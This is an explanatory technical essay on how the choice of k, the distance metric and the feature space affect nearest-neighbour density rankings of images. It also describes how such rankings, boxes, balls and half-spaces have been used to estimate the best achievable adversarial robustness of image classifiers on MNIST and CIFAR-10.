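Studies of outlier detection differ on how much k matters. *Bagged Regularized k-Distances for Anomaly Detection* (Cai, Yang and colleagues, 2023) states that distance-based methods "suffer heavily" from sensitivity to the choice of k. But *Understanding the limitations of self-supervised learning for tabular anomaly detection* (2023) reports that detection with nearest-neighbour distances stayed fairly stable as k changed, when averaged over a standard collection of datasets. The local outlier factor, a related method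 that compares each point's density with that of its neighbours, was more sensitive to k.

Both claims can be true. The 2023 experiments suggest that the anomalies in those datasets already lie well apart from the normal data, and such points have distant neighbours at any reasonable k. The choice of k should matter when anomalies form small clusters or when normal data form groups of different sizes, as in the cases above. Averaging over many datasets can hide this effect, and so can averaging each method's results over k, as Bouman and colleagues did for values from 5 to 30. Their averages don't show how any one value performed.

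*When Normality Shifts* (2026) tested neighbourhood sizes on 15 datasets and got the best results at 3, stable results from 5 to 10 and slightly worse ones at 15. It attributes the decline to neighbours from other clusters. However, it uses these neighbourhoods in training a network, so the numbers don't transfer directly to a ranking by r_k.

Choosing k is difficult because the true density is usually unknown, so there is nothing to check the ranking against. Cai and colleagues explain why two standard ways of choosing k without it fail for their estimator, which generalises the usual one. Choosing the k that makes the data most likely requires a density that integrates to 1, which the nearest-neighbour estimate does not. Cross-validation, which tests the estimate on points left out of it, requires an integral over the whole space that is infeasible to compute in many dimensions.

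Their own solution avoids choosing one k by giving each point a weighted average of its distances to many neighbours. The weights minimise an upper bound on the error of the density estimate. The method does this on several random subsets of the data and averages the results, which also saves computing time. The guarantees assume that the density changes gradually and stays above zero throughout a cube. Photographs don't satisfy this assumption because they lie near a thin curved surface.

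Another approach picks k separately for each point. *Quantifying Statistical Significance of Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection via Selective Inference* (2025) scores a test point by

$$\log r_k(x) - \frac{\log k}{d}$$

and describes a method that takes the k with the highest score. The subtracted term removes the growth in distance that we would expect at constant density, so scores at different k become comparable. A ship photograph from the earlier example would score low at k = 5 and high at k = 20, and the method would treat it as sparse. In effect, a point counts as sparse if it looks sparse at any scale. The correction works only with the right d, though. If we put in the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image instead of an intrinsic dimension of around 20, the subtracted term almost vanishes and the method will nearly always choose the largest k on offer.

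The simplest approach is to try many values of k and compare the results. *The Solar System Notification Alert Processing System (SNAPS)* (2024) did this in a search for unusual asteroids, using a grid from k = 2 to k = 4,096. It compared the results at each value with those at the two extremes, which it treats as overfitting and underfitting, and chose a compromise between them. The smaller values need no separate searches, because a search for the 4,096 nearest neighbours also finds all the closer ones.

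### The values in robustness research

Mahloujifar and colleagues used k = 50 to estimate the best achievable robustness and report no results for any other value. They varied the share of images treated as dense and the number of boxes used to cover those images. Fifty is a sensible choice with respect to noise and near-duplicates, but it is unclear from the paper whether 10 or 500 would have led to a different estimate. On CIFAR-10, the neighbour search took 76 minutes and the steps after it about two hours, so testing a few more values would have been practical.

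Their method uses the ranking only to divide the images into a dense group and a sparse group. Changing k therefore affects their result only if it moves images from one group to the other.

Zhang and colleagues tested their choice of k = 5 by repeating the CIFAR-10 analysis for an adversarially trained network with k = 10, 100 and 1,000. Each time, attacks still succeeded more often on test images that were farther from the training data. They present these results as histograms without a correlation coefficient, so we can't tell exactly how much the strength of the trend changes with k.

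The trend persists when k changes two-hundredfold, even though individual images change places, because it compares large groups, and many images can switch groups without removing the difference between them. For example, if attacks succeed on 20% of the denser half of 10,000 test images and 60% of the sparser half, and a different k moves 500 randomly chosen images from each half to the other, the rates become 24% and 56%. The trend is still clear after 1,000 images have switched, and it would disappear only if half of each group did.

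A larger k could change the trend more than random swaps would if it mainly moved small clusters or images from lower-dimensional surfaces in the ranking, and these happened to be unusually easy or hard to attack. The test by Zhang and colleagues makes this unlikely for their network and dataset. A single image could still rank as dense at one k and sparse at another, so the test doesn't make the distance reliable for judging individual images.

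The largest k tested, 1,000, is a fifth of a CIFAR-10 class, which has 5,000 training images. If most of an image's neighbours belong to its own class, the mean distance to 1,000 of them mostly measures how far the image lies from the bulk of that class, and depends little on how crowded its immediate surroundings are. Since the trend looks much the same at k = 5 and k = 1,000, it may arise because images on the outskirts of their class are easier to attack, with the density of their immediate surroundings adding little.

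## How do the metric and the feature space change the ranking?

Changing the metric or the feature space changes the distances, so a point can get different neighbours as well as a different rank, whereas changing k picks a different neighbour from the same sorted list of distances. The main robustness studies differ on both the metric and the space. Mahloujifar and colleagues used l1 on pixels, and Zhang and colleagues used l2 on network features.

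### l1 against l2

For any two points with d coordinates,

$$\ell_2 \;\le\; \ell_1 \;\le\; \sqrt{d}\;\ell_2$$

The l1 and l2 distances between two points are equal when the points differ in a single coordinate. When the points differ equally in all d coordinates, the l1 distance is √d times the l2 distance, a factor of 28 for MNIST and about 55 for CIFAR-10. The ratio of l1 to l2 therefore measures how widely a difference is spread over the coordinates.

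Suppose image A differs from its nearest neighbour in one coordinate by 1, the full range from black to white. Image B differs from its nearest neighbour by 0.05 in each of 100 coordinates.

| Image | l1 distance to neighbour | l2 distance | l-infinity distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

With k = 1, A ranks as denser than B under l1 but less dense under l2. The l2 distance squares the differences before adding them, so one large difference counts for more than many small ones with the same total.

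This is an extreme case, but in high dimensions a small difference can also reverse the ranking. In 20 dimensions, a twofold difference in density changes r_k by only 3.4%, which is outweighed if the ratio of l1 to l2 is 5% higher for one image's neighbours than for another's. Differences in the ratio of this size seem likely among photographs. A plane against a clear sky may differ from similar pictures mostly along its outline, while a picture of foliage differs from its neighbours a little everywhere. Ranking by l1 instead of l2 would then move the foliage towards the sparse end.

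Another reason to be careful with l1 is that rotating the coordinate axes changes l1 distances but not l2 distances. For points along a line parallel to an axis, both metrics give the same r_k. If the line instead runs along the diagonal of a 100-dimensional space, the l2 distances stay the same but every l1 distance becomes ten times as long, so l1 ranks the diagonal line as much sparser.

Loftsgaarden and Quesenberry's remark that any metric would work applies to data that fill the whole space. Photographs instead lie near a curved surface whose orientation varies, so an image's rank under the l1 metric depends partly on the direction in which similar images vary.

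### Ranking in l1 when the attacker works in l-infinity

An attacker with an l-infinity budget of 0.1 can turn image B into its nearest neighbour, because no coordinate has to change by more than 0.05, but can't do the same with image A. Here l2 ranks the two images in the same order as l-infinity, while l1 reverses the order.

When a difference between two images is spread evenly over more coordinates at a fixed l2 length, its l1 length grows and its l-infinity length shrinks. This makes l1 an odd choice for finding images that an l-infinity attacker can reach from one another.

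Mahloujifar and colleagues use l1 distances to rank the images and to cluster the dense ones, even against l-infinity attackers. Against l2 attackers, they use l2 neighbour distances as the radii of balls. They don't explain why they chose l1, so any reason we suggest is conjecture.

The reason for using l1 may have been to have one metric for both ranking and clustering. Clustering in l1 is convenient because the point with the smallest total l1 distance to the points in a cluster is the median of each coordinate, and l-infinity has no equally simple rule. But clustering in l2 is convenient too, since it can use the mean.

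The method covers each cluster with a box, whose sides can have different lengths. This may be another reason, because l1 also handles the coordinates one by one. But the points within a fixed l-infinity distance of a centre form a box, so by this reasoning l-infinity should work better than l1.

Cost doesn't explain much either. They searched for neighbours with a ball tree, a data structure that works with l1, l2 and l-infinity alike.

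Ranking by l-infinity distance would leave many images almost tied, because most of the distances are close to 1. Two images made of random numbers between 0 and 1 typically differ by about 0.98 in at least one of their 3,072 values, and two handwritten digits usually have some pixel that is white in one and black in the other. That would explain the decision not to use l-infinity, but l2 also avoids these near-ties and fits the attacker better.

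The mismatch doesn't invalidate the estimate, because the method still measures adversarial risk in the attacker's metric: once it has chosen a region, it enlarges the region by the l-infinity budget and counts the images inside. A bad ranking can only lead it to a less robust region than the best one available, so if the choice of l1 did any harm, it made the estimated limit on robustness too pessimistic. Repeating the search with an l2 ranking would show by how much, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

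### Do lower norms cope better with high dimensions?

The other possible reason for choosing l1 is that it might suffer less from distance concentration, the tendency of distances in high dimensions to become alike. Aggarwal, Hinneburg and Keim made this argument in 2001. The l1 and l2 distances belong to a family in which the length of a difference x is

$$\|x\|_p = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{d} |x_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

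with p = 1 and p = 2. The formula also works for p below 1, although a detour through a third point can then be shorter than the direct route, and ball trees don't allow for that.

Aggarwal and his co-authors drew two points x and y at random from a unit cube and compared their distances from the corner at the origin. Tyukin, Grechuk and colleagues (2025), in *When fractional quasi p-norms concentrate*, restate the result, which for large d is

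$$\mathbb{E}\,\big|\,\|x\|_p - \|y\|_p\big| \;\approx\; G\,\frac{d^{\,1/p - 1/2}}{(p+1)^{1/p}\,\sqrt{2p+1}}$$

where G is a constant. For small p this gap is enormous, but so are the distances. Dividing the gap by the typical distance, which is (d/(p+1))^(1/p), leaves only

$$\frac{G}{\sqrt{(2p+1)\,d}}$$

Going from l2 to l1 therefore increases the relative gap by a factor of √(5/3), or about 29%. We would get the same improvement by keeping l2 and removing 40% of the dimensions. Even with p close to zero, the gap is only about 2.2 times as large as in l2.

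More contrast doesn't necessarily make a better ranking. Squaring all the l2 distances doubles their relative spread without changing any point's rank. For random images with 3,072 values, the distance from the origin varies by about 0.8% in l2, 1.0% in l1 and 1.6% in squared l2. Squared l2 therefore has more contrast than l1, and l2 has less, although l2 and squared l2 rank the images identically.

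Mirkes, Allohibi and Gorban (2020) tested the argument on simulated and real data in *Fractional norms and quasinorms do not help to overcome the curse*, and confirmed that l1 has more contrast than l2. l1 had the higher contrast in 99.4% of 1,000 simulated datasets of ten random points in ten dimensions, and in practically all datasets of 100 points. But the advantage shrank as they added dimensions, because the contrast of both metrics approached zero.

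They then compared eight values of p on 37 classification problems with between 4 and 5,000 coordinates, letting the 11 nearest neighbours vote on the label. The smallest value, p = 0.01, gives the highest contrast, but both it and l-infinity were among the worst performers.

The difference between l1 and l2 was smaller. Mirkes and colleagues compared the metrics nine times, using three quality measures on data prepared in three ways. l1 had the best average rank in six comparisons and p = 0.5 in the other three. A test that corrected for comparing eight metrics at once found no significant difference between l1, l2 and p = 0.5. Direct tests of l1 against l2, without that correction, favoured l1 in seven of the nine cases. l1 may therefore have a small advantage, but it was also more sensitive to how the data were prepared. Rescaling every coordinate to run from 0 to 1 significantly changed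 the accuracy of l1 but had almost no effect on that of l2.

In a more recent comparison on images, l1 and l2 gave almost the same accuracy. *Evolutionary Adaptive Metric Learning* (Touza, 2026) reports nearest-neighbour accuracies of 80.3% for l1 and 80.2% for l2 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, after compressing each picture to 40 numbers. On a set of handwritten digits, the accuracies were 98.0% for l1 and 97.6% for l2.

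All these results are for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which do well when close neighbours share a label. A density ranking doesn't use labels, so the results are only indirect evidence about whether l1 or l2 would rank images better.

Tyukin and colleagues proved that choosing a small p can't prevent concentration for a broad class of distributions. If the coordinates are independent and identically distributed, and aren't too often close to zero, then for every p

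$$\Pr\left(1-\delta \;\le\; \frac{\|x\|_p}{(d\,\mu_p)^{1/p}} \;\le\; 1+\delta\right) \;\ge\; 1 - 2e^{-d\,f(\delta)}$$

Here μ_p is the average of |x_i|^p, so the fraction compares a distance with its typical value. The function f(δ) is positive and doesn't depend on p. The probability that a distance differs from its typical value by a proportion greater than δ therefore shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions, at a rate of at least f(δ) for every p.

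The exceptions are distributions in which coordinates are often at or near zero. Suppose one pair of images differs by 1 in 100 pixels and another pair differs by 1 in 101 pixels. Their l1 distances differ by 1%, but with p = 0.01 the second distance is 2.7 times the first. MNIST might behave a little like this, because much of the background is black in every image. This probably wouldn't help with ranking, because with p = 0.01 a pixel that changes by a single step out of 255 counts about 95% as much as one that changes from black to white, so the distance mostly measures how many pixels differ at all.

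Distance contrast is a weak reason to prefer l1 for ranking images by density, and l2 looks like the better default against an l-infinity attacker.

### Pixels or network features

Pixel distances compare each pixel only with the pixel in the same position, a problem that no choice of p can solve. In an MNIST-sized image with a white vertical stripe, one pixel wide, on a black background, moving the stripe one pixel to the right changes 56 pixels completely, for an l2 distance of about 7.5. Deleting the stripe changes only 28 pixels, for a distance of about 5.3. A blank image is therefore closer to the original than a slightly shifted copy is, in both l1 and l2.

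Brightness has a similar effect. Adding 0.1 to all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image moves it by 5.5 in l2, about as far as turning ten black pixels white. In l1, the brightness change is about ten times as large as the pixel change, 307 against 30. Brightness and position, like contrast, can therefore give a common kind of picture a large r_k.

Touza's experiments show that irrelevant variation can greatly reduce the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier. He generated points whose class depended on three coordinates, then added coordinates unrelated to the class. With l2 distance, accuracy fell from 91% to 65% when he added four irrelevant coordinates and to 58% when he added eight. Guessing would give about 50%. A version of the classifier that used the labels to learn a weight for each coordinate stayed above 90%.

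A network trained to recognise objects also learns from labels what to ignore, which is the main argument for measuring distance in its feature space. Zhang and colleagues rejected l2 distance between pixels because it doesn't reflect how far apart two images are along the surface on which real images lie. They considered standard methods of compressing the pixels, such as principal component analysis, good enough for MNIST but not for CIFAR-10. But they show their trend only in feature space, so we can't tell how much of it would appear with pixel distances.

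Distances in feature space can also miss changes that make an image easier to attack. Zhang and colleagues faded MNIST digits by multiplying every pixel value, on a scale from −0.5 to 0.5, by 0.7. Attacks then succeeded far more often, but the digits' feature-space distances to the training images barely changed.

The change would have been easier to see in pixel space. Suppose every pixel is fully black or white, and a digit differs from its nearest training image in 25 of them. The l2 distance between them is 5. Fading the digit increases it to about 5.9, because every pixel now differs at least a little. It would take a three- to ninefold fall in density to lengthen r_k by that much, if the intrinsic dimension is between 7 and 13, as Pope and colleagues estimated for MNIST. Distances in a feature space that discards contrast can't show that an image has unusual contrast, even when that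 contrast makes the image easy to attack.

Pixel space has a practical advantage for estimating the best achievable robustness. The attacker's budget limits changes to pixels, so the method has to determine which images lie within, for example, 8/255 of a given region. Converting a distance in feature space to the size of a pixel change would require analysing the network.

### Layers, scaling and normalisation

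Each layer of a network has its own feature space. Early layers respond to details such as edges at particular positions, so distances there still resemble pixel distances. In the last layers, images of the same class tend to lie close together even when they look different. Zhang and colleagues used late layers. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, they took the first fully connected layer, which combines information from the whole image. For CIFAR-10, they took the last pooling layer, which averages the features over all positions.

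The ranking also depends on the scale of each feature. If one feature ranges from 0 to 100 and another from 0 to 1, the l2 distance depends almost entirely on the first. Standardising the features, so that each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, gives them equal influence. Zhang and colleagues did this when they compared whole datasets, but they describe no such step for ranking the images within a dataset. Standardising doesn't always help, because it can amplify features that contain mostly noise. In Touza's experiment, the irrelevant coordinates were harmful even though they had the same range as the useful ones.

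A different kind of normalisation rescales each image's whole feature vector to length 1. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) used it in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* to detect images unlike anything in the training set, flagging those with a large r_k in l2 on the rescaled features. The squared distance between two rescaled vectors is 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between them, so the distance depends only on their directions.

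Rescaling each feature vector to unit length can change which image is nearest. Suppose three images have the features (3, 4), (4, 3) and (6, 8). Before rescaling, (4, 3) is 1.4 away from (3, 4), and (6, 8) is 5 away. After rescaling, (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8), so the distance between them is zero, while (4, 3) becomes (0.8, 0.6) and is 0.28 away. Dividing out amplitudes, as Huang and colleagues did, has a similar effect.

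Sun and colleagues found that neighbour distances did not perform well when computed directly on a standard classifier's features. They describe a "compact and normalized feature space" as the key to success. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) still uses their approach. The usual metric in this field is l2. *Far Away in the Deep Space* (2022), which looks for unfamiliar regions within an image, reports that l2 worked best of several distance functions.

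The way a network is trained also changes its feature space. Sun and colleagues compared two networks with the same architecture, both trained on CIFAR-10, using k = 50 and 512 features. One had standard training, and the other had supervised contrastive training, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space and pushes other images away. They set the threshold on r_k so that 95% of CIFAR-10 images were classified as familiar, then tested images from five other collections.

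| Images from elsewhere | Passed as familiar, standard training | Passed as familiar, contrastive training |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 28.0% | 2.4% |
| Scenes (iSUN) | 24.7% | 20.1% |
| Average of five collections | 29.2% | 11.1% |

The contrastive network trained for 500 passes through the data and the standard one for 100, so longer training may account for part of the improvement. With the same images, metric and k, changing the network and its training moved many of the foreign images from the familiar side of the threshold to the unfamiliar side. A statement that an image lies in a sparse region of feature space is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the network and how it was trained.

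These results don't necessarily show which features are best for robustness research, because telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs is a different task from ranking those photographs by r_k. Mapping each class to a compact cluster helps with the first task but could make the second harder. For example, a network that maps every deer to almost the same point separates deer from house numbers very well, but it leaves hardly any difference in r_k between common and rare pictures of deer.

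### Judging a network by its own features

Using a network's features to explain its weaknesses is partly circular. The features determine the network's decision, so an image can have unusual features simply because the network handles it poorly, even if similar images are common in the training data.

Suppose training has moved all training images of one class to −1 along some feature and all those of another class to +1, with the decision boundary at 0. A test image at 0.9 is 0.1 from the nearest training image and 0.9 from the boundary, while a test image at 0.2 is 0.8 from the nearest training image and 0.2 from the boundary. The two distances add up to 1 for any test image between 0 and 1, so the images with the lowest estimated density are always the ones closest to the boundary.

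A cat that looks rather like a dog might land at 0.2 because it is ambiguous. The training set could contain many similar cats, but the network learned the labels of those particular pictures and so moved them closer to +1. Attacks change pixels, and a small margin in feature space doesn't guarantee a small margin in pixel space, but we expect the two to be related. Attack success could then rise with r_k in feature space even if a shortage of training images didn't cause the rise.

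Zhang and colleagues partly answered this question by attacking an adversarially trained network and measuring each image's distance from the training data in two feature spaces, one from an adversarially trained network and one from a normally trained network. Distances in the two spaces aren't comparable in size, but in both, attacks succeeded more often on more distant images. The trend therefore doesn't depend on using the features of an adversarially trained network.

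The ranking could still depend on something the two networks share. Both learned from the same images and labels, and both may place the same ambiguous cats between the classes. A stronger test would measure the distances with a network trained without labels, since nothing in its training would put an image in a sparse region just because people find it hard to classify.

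## How is the ranking used to estimate the best achievable robustness?

Mahloujifar and colleagues used the ranking by r_k to search an image dataset for the region where a classifier's unavoidable errors would reduce its robustness least. A classifier whose errors lie in that region has the best achievable robustness.

### Why the slowest-growing error region sets the limit

The error region of a classifier f is the set of inputs on which it disagrees with the true label f*:

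$$E = \{x : f(x) \neq f^*(x)\}$$

The classifier's risk is μ(E), the probability of its error region E under the data distribution. The ε-expansion of E, written E_ε, contains E and every point within ε of it in the attacker's metric. The adversarial risk is μ(E_ε), the share of inputs that an attacker can push into the error region.

This definition uses the altered image's own true label, whereas benchmarks usually use the original image's label. The two labels are the same as long as no change within the budget alters what the picture shows.

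We can turn any region into a classifier that is wrong inside it and right everywhere else. So the lowest adversarial risk that any classifier with a risk of at least α could have is the smallest expansion of any region with a probability of at least α. This is the concentration function:

$$h(\mu, \alpha, \epsilon) = \inf_{E}\,\{\mu(E_\epsilon) : \mu(E) \ge \alpha\}$$

The intrinsic robustness is 1 − h. The condition on α is needed because a perfect classifier has an empty error region, which stays empty at any budget. Mahloujifar and colleagues set α to roughly the error rate of good classifiers, 1% for MNIST and 5% for CIFAR-10.

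For a standard normal distribution and an l2 attacker, mathematicians have known the answer since the 1970s:

$$h = \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha) + \epsilon\big)$$

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the one-dimensional normal distribution. With α = 5%, a budget of 1 raises the risk to 26% and a budget of 4 raises it to 99%, even for the best possible error region. In 784 dimensions a typical point is about 28 from the centre, so a change one seventh of that length makes nearly every input vulnerable. The formula doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, but the typical length grows with the square root of that number. For this reason, *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* says that the mean squared change needed for a high adversarial risk vanishes as the dimension grows.

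If photographs were distributed like this, no classifier that makes even a few mistakes could be robust. But their distribution is unknown, and nobody can check every possible region, so Mahloujifar and colleagues used a dataset in place of the distribution and considered only regions of a simple shape.

### Boxing in the dense images

Mahloujifar and colleagues looked for an error region at least ε away from every dense cluster of images, so that the attacker could not move whole clusters into it. For an l-infinity attacker, the search works as follows.

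1. Compute r_50 in l1 for every training image and sort the images from densest to sparsest.
2. Take the densest fraction q and divide these images into T groups with k-means, a standard clustering method.
3. Cover each group with the smallest box that has the group's centre as its own centre.
4. Widen every box by ε on all sides. Everything outside the widened boxes is the error region.
5. Count the images in the error region to get the risk, and the images outside the original boxes to get the adversarial risk.
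6. If the risk is at least α, try a larger q, and otherwise a smaller one. Stop when the range of possible values is no wider than 0.005.

The count in step 5 uses the original boxes because an image inside one of them can't leave the widened box with a change of ε or less. Only images outside all the original boxes can reach the error region. A few of these may be in a narrow gap between two boxes and unable to reach it, so the count can be slightly too high but not too low.

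Suppose ten points lie on a line. Four form a cluster at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, four form another at 1, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03, and two strays lie at 0.4 and 0.6. Let k = 2, T = 2, ε = 0.1 and α = 20%. The clustered points each have an r_2 of 0.01 or 0.02. The strays have r_2 values of 0.37 and 0.40, so they come last in the ranking.

| Fraction q | Original boxes | Risk | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
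| 0.5 | 0 to 0.02, and 1.01 to 1.02 | 20% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0 to 0.03, and 1 to 1.03 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.9 | −0.22 to 0.4, and 1 to 1.03 | 10% | 10% |

With q = 0.8, the widened boxes run from −0.1 to 0.13 and from 0.9 to 1.13. Only the strays are outside them, and no other point is within 0.1 of the error region, so the error stays at 20% after expansion. If the classifier were instead wrong at 0 and 0.01, its error would also start at 20%, but the attacker could push 0.02 and 0.03 into the error region and raise the error to 40%.

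The other two rows show why the search varies q. With q = 0.5 (taking 0 as the fifth point, which ties with three others), the boxes are too small to cover their clusters, leaving the points at 0.03, 1 and 1.03 exposed, although the risk is the same as before. With q = 0.9, one box must stretch to include 0.4, which leaves only one error, fewer than α requires. The best choice is the largest q that still leaves enough errors. Mahloujifar and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10, where risk and adversarial risk both fell as q rose.

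The neighbour search has to run only once for each dataset, but the clustering must run once for each value of q, or eight times in a full search.

### What the boxes found

On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the best setting used 40 boxes for the densest 73.4% of training images, or about 900 images per box. The resulting error region contained 5.94% of the test images, and its expansion contained 18.13%. A classifier with about 6% ordinary error and 82% robustness is therefore possible in principle, although nobody knows how to train one with this error region.

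The ranking is only loosely connected to whether an image is in the error region. Of the training images, 26.6% ranked as sparse, but only 13.7% were outside the original boxes and 5.5% outside the widened ones. About half of the sparse images were therefore inside boxes drawn for the dense ones. To be in the error region, an image must be outside all 40 widened boxes, so for each box at least one of the image's 3,072 values must be more than 8/255 beyond the box's original range. About one in five sparse images meets this condition.

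To compare this limit with a real network, Mahloujifar and colleagues raised α to the error rate of the adversarially trained classifiers that Madry and colleagues published in 2018.

| Dataset and budget | | Ordinary error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Trained network | 1.20% | 10.70% |
| | Best region found | 1.35% | 8.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Trained network | 12.70% | 52.96% |
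| | Best region found | 14.22% | 29.21% |

The researchers concluded that the MNIST network was close to the limit. On CIFAR-10, the gap between the network's robustness and the limit was almost 24 percentage points, which concentration can't explain. Either better training could close the gap, or something else prevents a network from learning a classifier that robust.

### What the convergence theorem covers

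Mahloujifar and colleagues proved that their approach converges to the true concentration function, h, under mild conditions on the distribution. The theorem concerns the smallest adversarial risk, measured on the sample, among all error regions that consist of everything outside T boxes. This minimum approaches h with probability 1 as T grows, provided the sample contains at least T⁴ images.

The theorem assumes the true minimum, which the search by ranking and clustering isn't guaranteed to find. Even k-means alone can converge to a poor grouping, so Mahloujifar and colleagues ran the method ten times with different starting points and reported the average.

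The sample sizes are also far from what the theory needs. With 40 boxes, T⁴ is 2.56 million, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. We can check the bound behind the proof directly. In n dimensions with m images, it limits the probability that some region's share of the sample differs from its true probability by δ or more to

$$8\,e^{\,nT\log T\log m \;-\; m\delta^2/128}$$

For n = 3,072, T = 40 and m = 50,000, the positive part of the exponent is about 4.9 million, and the negative part can't exceed 391. The bound on the probability is therefore far greater than 1, so it rules nothing out.

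Confidence in the 18.13% has to come from the test images instead. Mahloujifar and colleagues fixed the boxes before counting how many of the 10,000 test images fell outside them, and the sampling error on that count is only about 0.4 percentage points. This check is needed because the same region had an adversarial risk of 13.69% on the training images. With 75 boxes and a budget of 16/255, the gap was wider, at 19.77% on training images and 28.83% on test images. A small optimistic bias remains because they chose the number of boxes by its result on the test set.

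The 82% is a lower bound on the intrinsic robustness, because the test images show that a region this robust exists but don't rule out a more robust one.

### Balls instead of boxes for l2

For l2 attackers, Mahloujifar and colleagues used the neighbour distance differently. Their first algorithm built the safe area from boxes, whereas their second builds the error region from T balls. It tries every training image u as the centre of a ball and sets the radius to r_k(u), so the ball contains the k nearest images. It then enlarges the radius by ε and counts how many images this adds. The ball that gains the fewest images becomes part of the error region, and the algorithm ignores the images already covered when it searches for the next ball.

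The algorithm uses r_k only as a ball's radius and never sorts images by it. It also varies k instead of fixing it at 50. With five balls and α = 5%, the error region must hold 2,500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, so the algorithm tries every k from 500 to 2,500 for the first ball.

In the ten-point example, a ball of radius 0.2 around 0.4 contains both strays. Enlarging the radius to 0.3 adds no points, so this algorithm also places the errors on the strays. For each ball, it compares every centre with every other image, so its running time grows with the square of the dataset's size.

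For CIFAR-10 and an l2 budget of 0.98, the error region made of balls grew only from 5.12% to 6.56%. Gilmer and colleagues had earlier proposed putting all errors on one side of a single flat boundary. On CIFAR-10, this much simpler region did just as well, growing from 5.27% to 6.47%. On MNIST, with a budget of 4.74, the balls were clearly better, at 10.09% against 23.40%.

### Half-spaces raise the estimate

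The flat boundary turned out to be the better idea for l-infinity attackers as well. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, replaced the boxes with a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary:

$$H = \{x : w^\top x + b \le 0\}$$

The unit vector w sets the direction of the boundary, and b sets its position. The l-infinity distance from a point x outside H to H is (w·x + b)/‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the l1 length of w. Expanding the half-space by ε therefore only moves its boundary, so one can count the exposed images exactly.

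The method computes the principal components of the images, the directions in which they vary most, and doesn't use neighbour distances. For each component w, it also tries versions that concentrate the weight on fewer pixels, by raising the entries of w to a power and rescaling. This reduces ‖w‖₁, which is smallest when all the weight is on one entry. A good direction has a small ‖w‖₁ and a large spread of images along it, so that few images lie just beyond the boundary of the half-space. The method then chooses b so that the half-space holds a share α of the images.

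This change reduced the estimated adversarial risk in every setting.

| Dataset | Required risk α | Budget | Adversarial risk, boxes | Adversarial risk, half-space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1% | 0.1 | 3.64% | 1.35% |
| MNIST | 1% | 0.3 | 7.24% | 1.75% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 5% | 0.2 | 14.82% | 6.82% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 2/255 | 8.13% | 5.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 8/255 | 18.13% | 6.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 16/255 | 28.83% | 7.34% |

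For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the lower bound on intrinsic robustness rose from about 82% to 93.7%. A classifier that gets 5% of images wrong can't be more than 95% robust, so the limit for α = 5% must lie between 93.7% and 95%, apart from sampling error.

The MNIST result also shows that the trained network is further from the best achievable robustness than it had seemed. At a budget of 0.3, the network's error under attack was 10.70%, close to the limit of 8.28% estimated with boxes. Using a half-space with about the same ordinary error lowers that estimate to 1.75%.

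### Why the density ranking led to a poor region

Prescott and colleagues also tested both methods on data for which they could calculate the lowest possible adversarial risk. They drew 30,000 points from a standard normal distribution in 784 dimensions and allowed l-infinity perturbations of up to 1. With α = 5%, the lowest possible risk is 25.95%. The half-space method gave an estimate of 26.37%, and the box method gave 89.75%. With α = 50%, the lowest possible risk is 84.13%. The half-space method gave 84.18%, but every region found with the box method expanded to include all the points.

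We can reproduce the failure with one cube around the centre. To leave 5% of the points outside the widened cube, its faces must be 3.99 from the centre, so those of the original cube are at 2.99. The attacker can reach the error region from any point that has at least one coordinate beyond 2.99. Each coordinate has only a 0.28% chance of being that large, but 89% of the points have at least one such coordinate among their 784. The cube has 1,568 faces and most points are close to at least one of them, whereas a half-space has only one boundary.

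The main obstacle is how the search chooses boxes, though, not their shape. Suppose a box is cut off at 1.64 in one coordinate and extends very far in all other directions. The outside of this box is practically a half-space, with an adversarial risk of about 26%. The theorem covers this box too, but the search fits each box tightly around a group of dense points, so it never tries this one.

The density ranking wouldn't help to find the best half-space for errors either, because the density there is almost exactly average. For a normal distribution, density depends only on the distance from the centre. The squared distance averages 784 over all points and 787 over the points in that half-space, with a standard deviation of 40.

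The intuition that errors do least harm in sparse regions works for ten points on a line but can fail in high dimensions. The adversarial risk depends on how many points lie just outside the error region, not on the density inside it. Points at one extreme along a single direction can have few neighbours across the border without being isolated in general. Photographs aren't normally distributed, but the results in the table suggest that the same happens with them.

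### Errors that a classifier would actually make

A half-space is a strange error region for an image classifier. If the direction w measured overall brightness, for example, the classifier would get the brightest 5% of images wrong and all others right. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can change the average brightness by at most 8/255, so most images would be safe. But no ordinary training method would produce such a classifier.

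Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, object that the concentration function ignores labels. Reassigning every label at random would make it hopeless to learn a robust classifier, but h would stay the same. In their example with two normally distributed classes, the best error region is a half-space at the far end of one class, where a point and all its neighbours have the same label. A trained classifier gets these points right and makes its mistakes near the boundary between the classes.

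Zhang and Evans therefore considered only error regions that contain enough ambiguous images. They used CIFAR-10H, a collection of labels that many people gave to each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. If η_y(x) is the share of people who chose label y for image x, and c is its official label, the image's label uncertainty is

$$1 - \eta_c(x) + \max_{y \neq c}\,\eta_y(x)$$

Suppose the official label is "cat", and 70% of people say cat and 25% say dog. The label uncertainty is then 1 − 0.70 + 0.25 = 0.55. It is 0 when everyone chooses the official label, 1 when another label is as popular as the official one, and 2 when everyone chooses the same different label.

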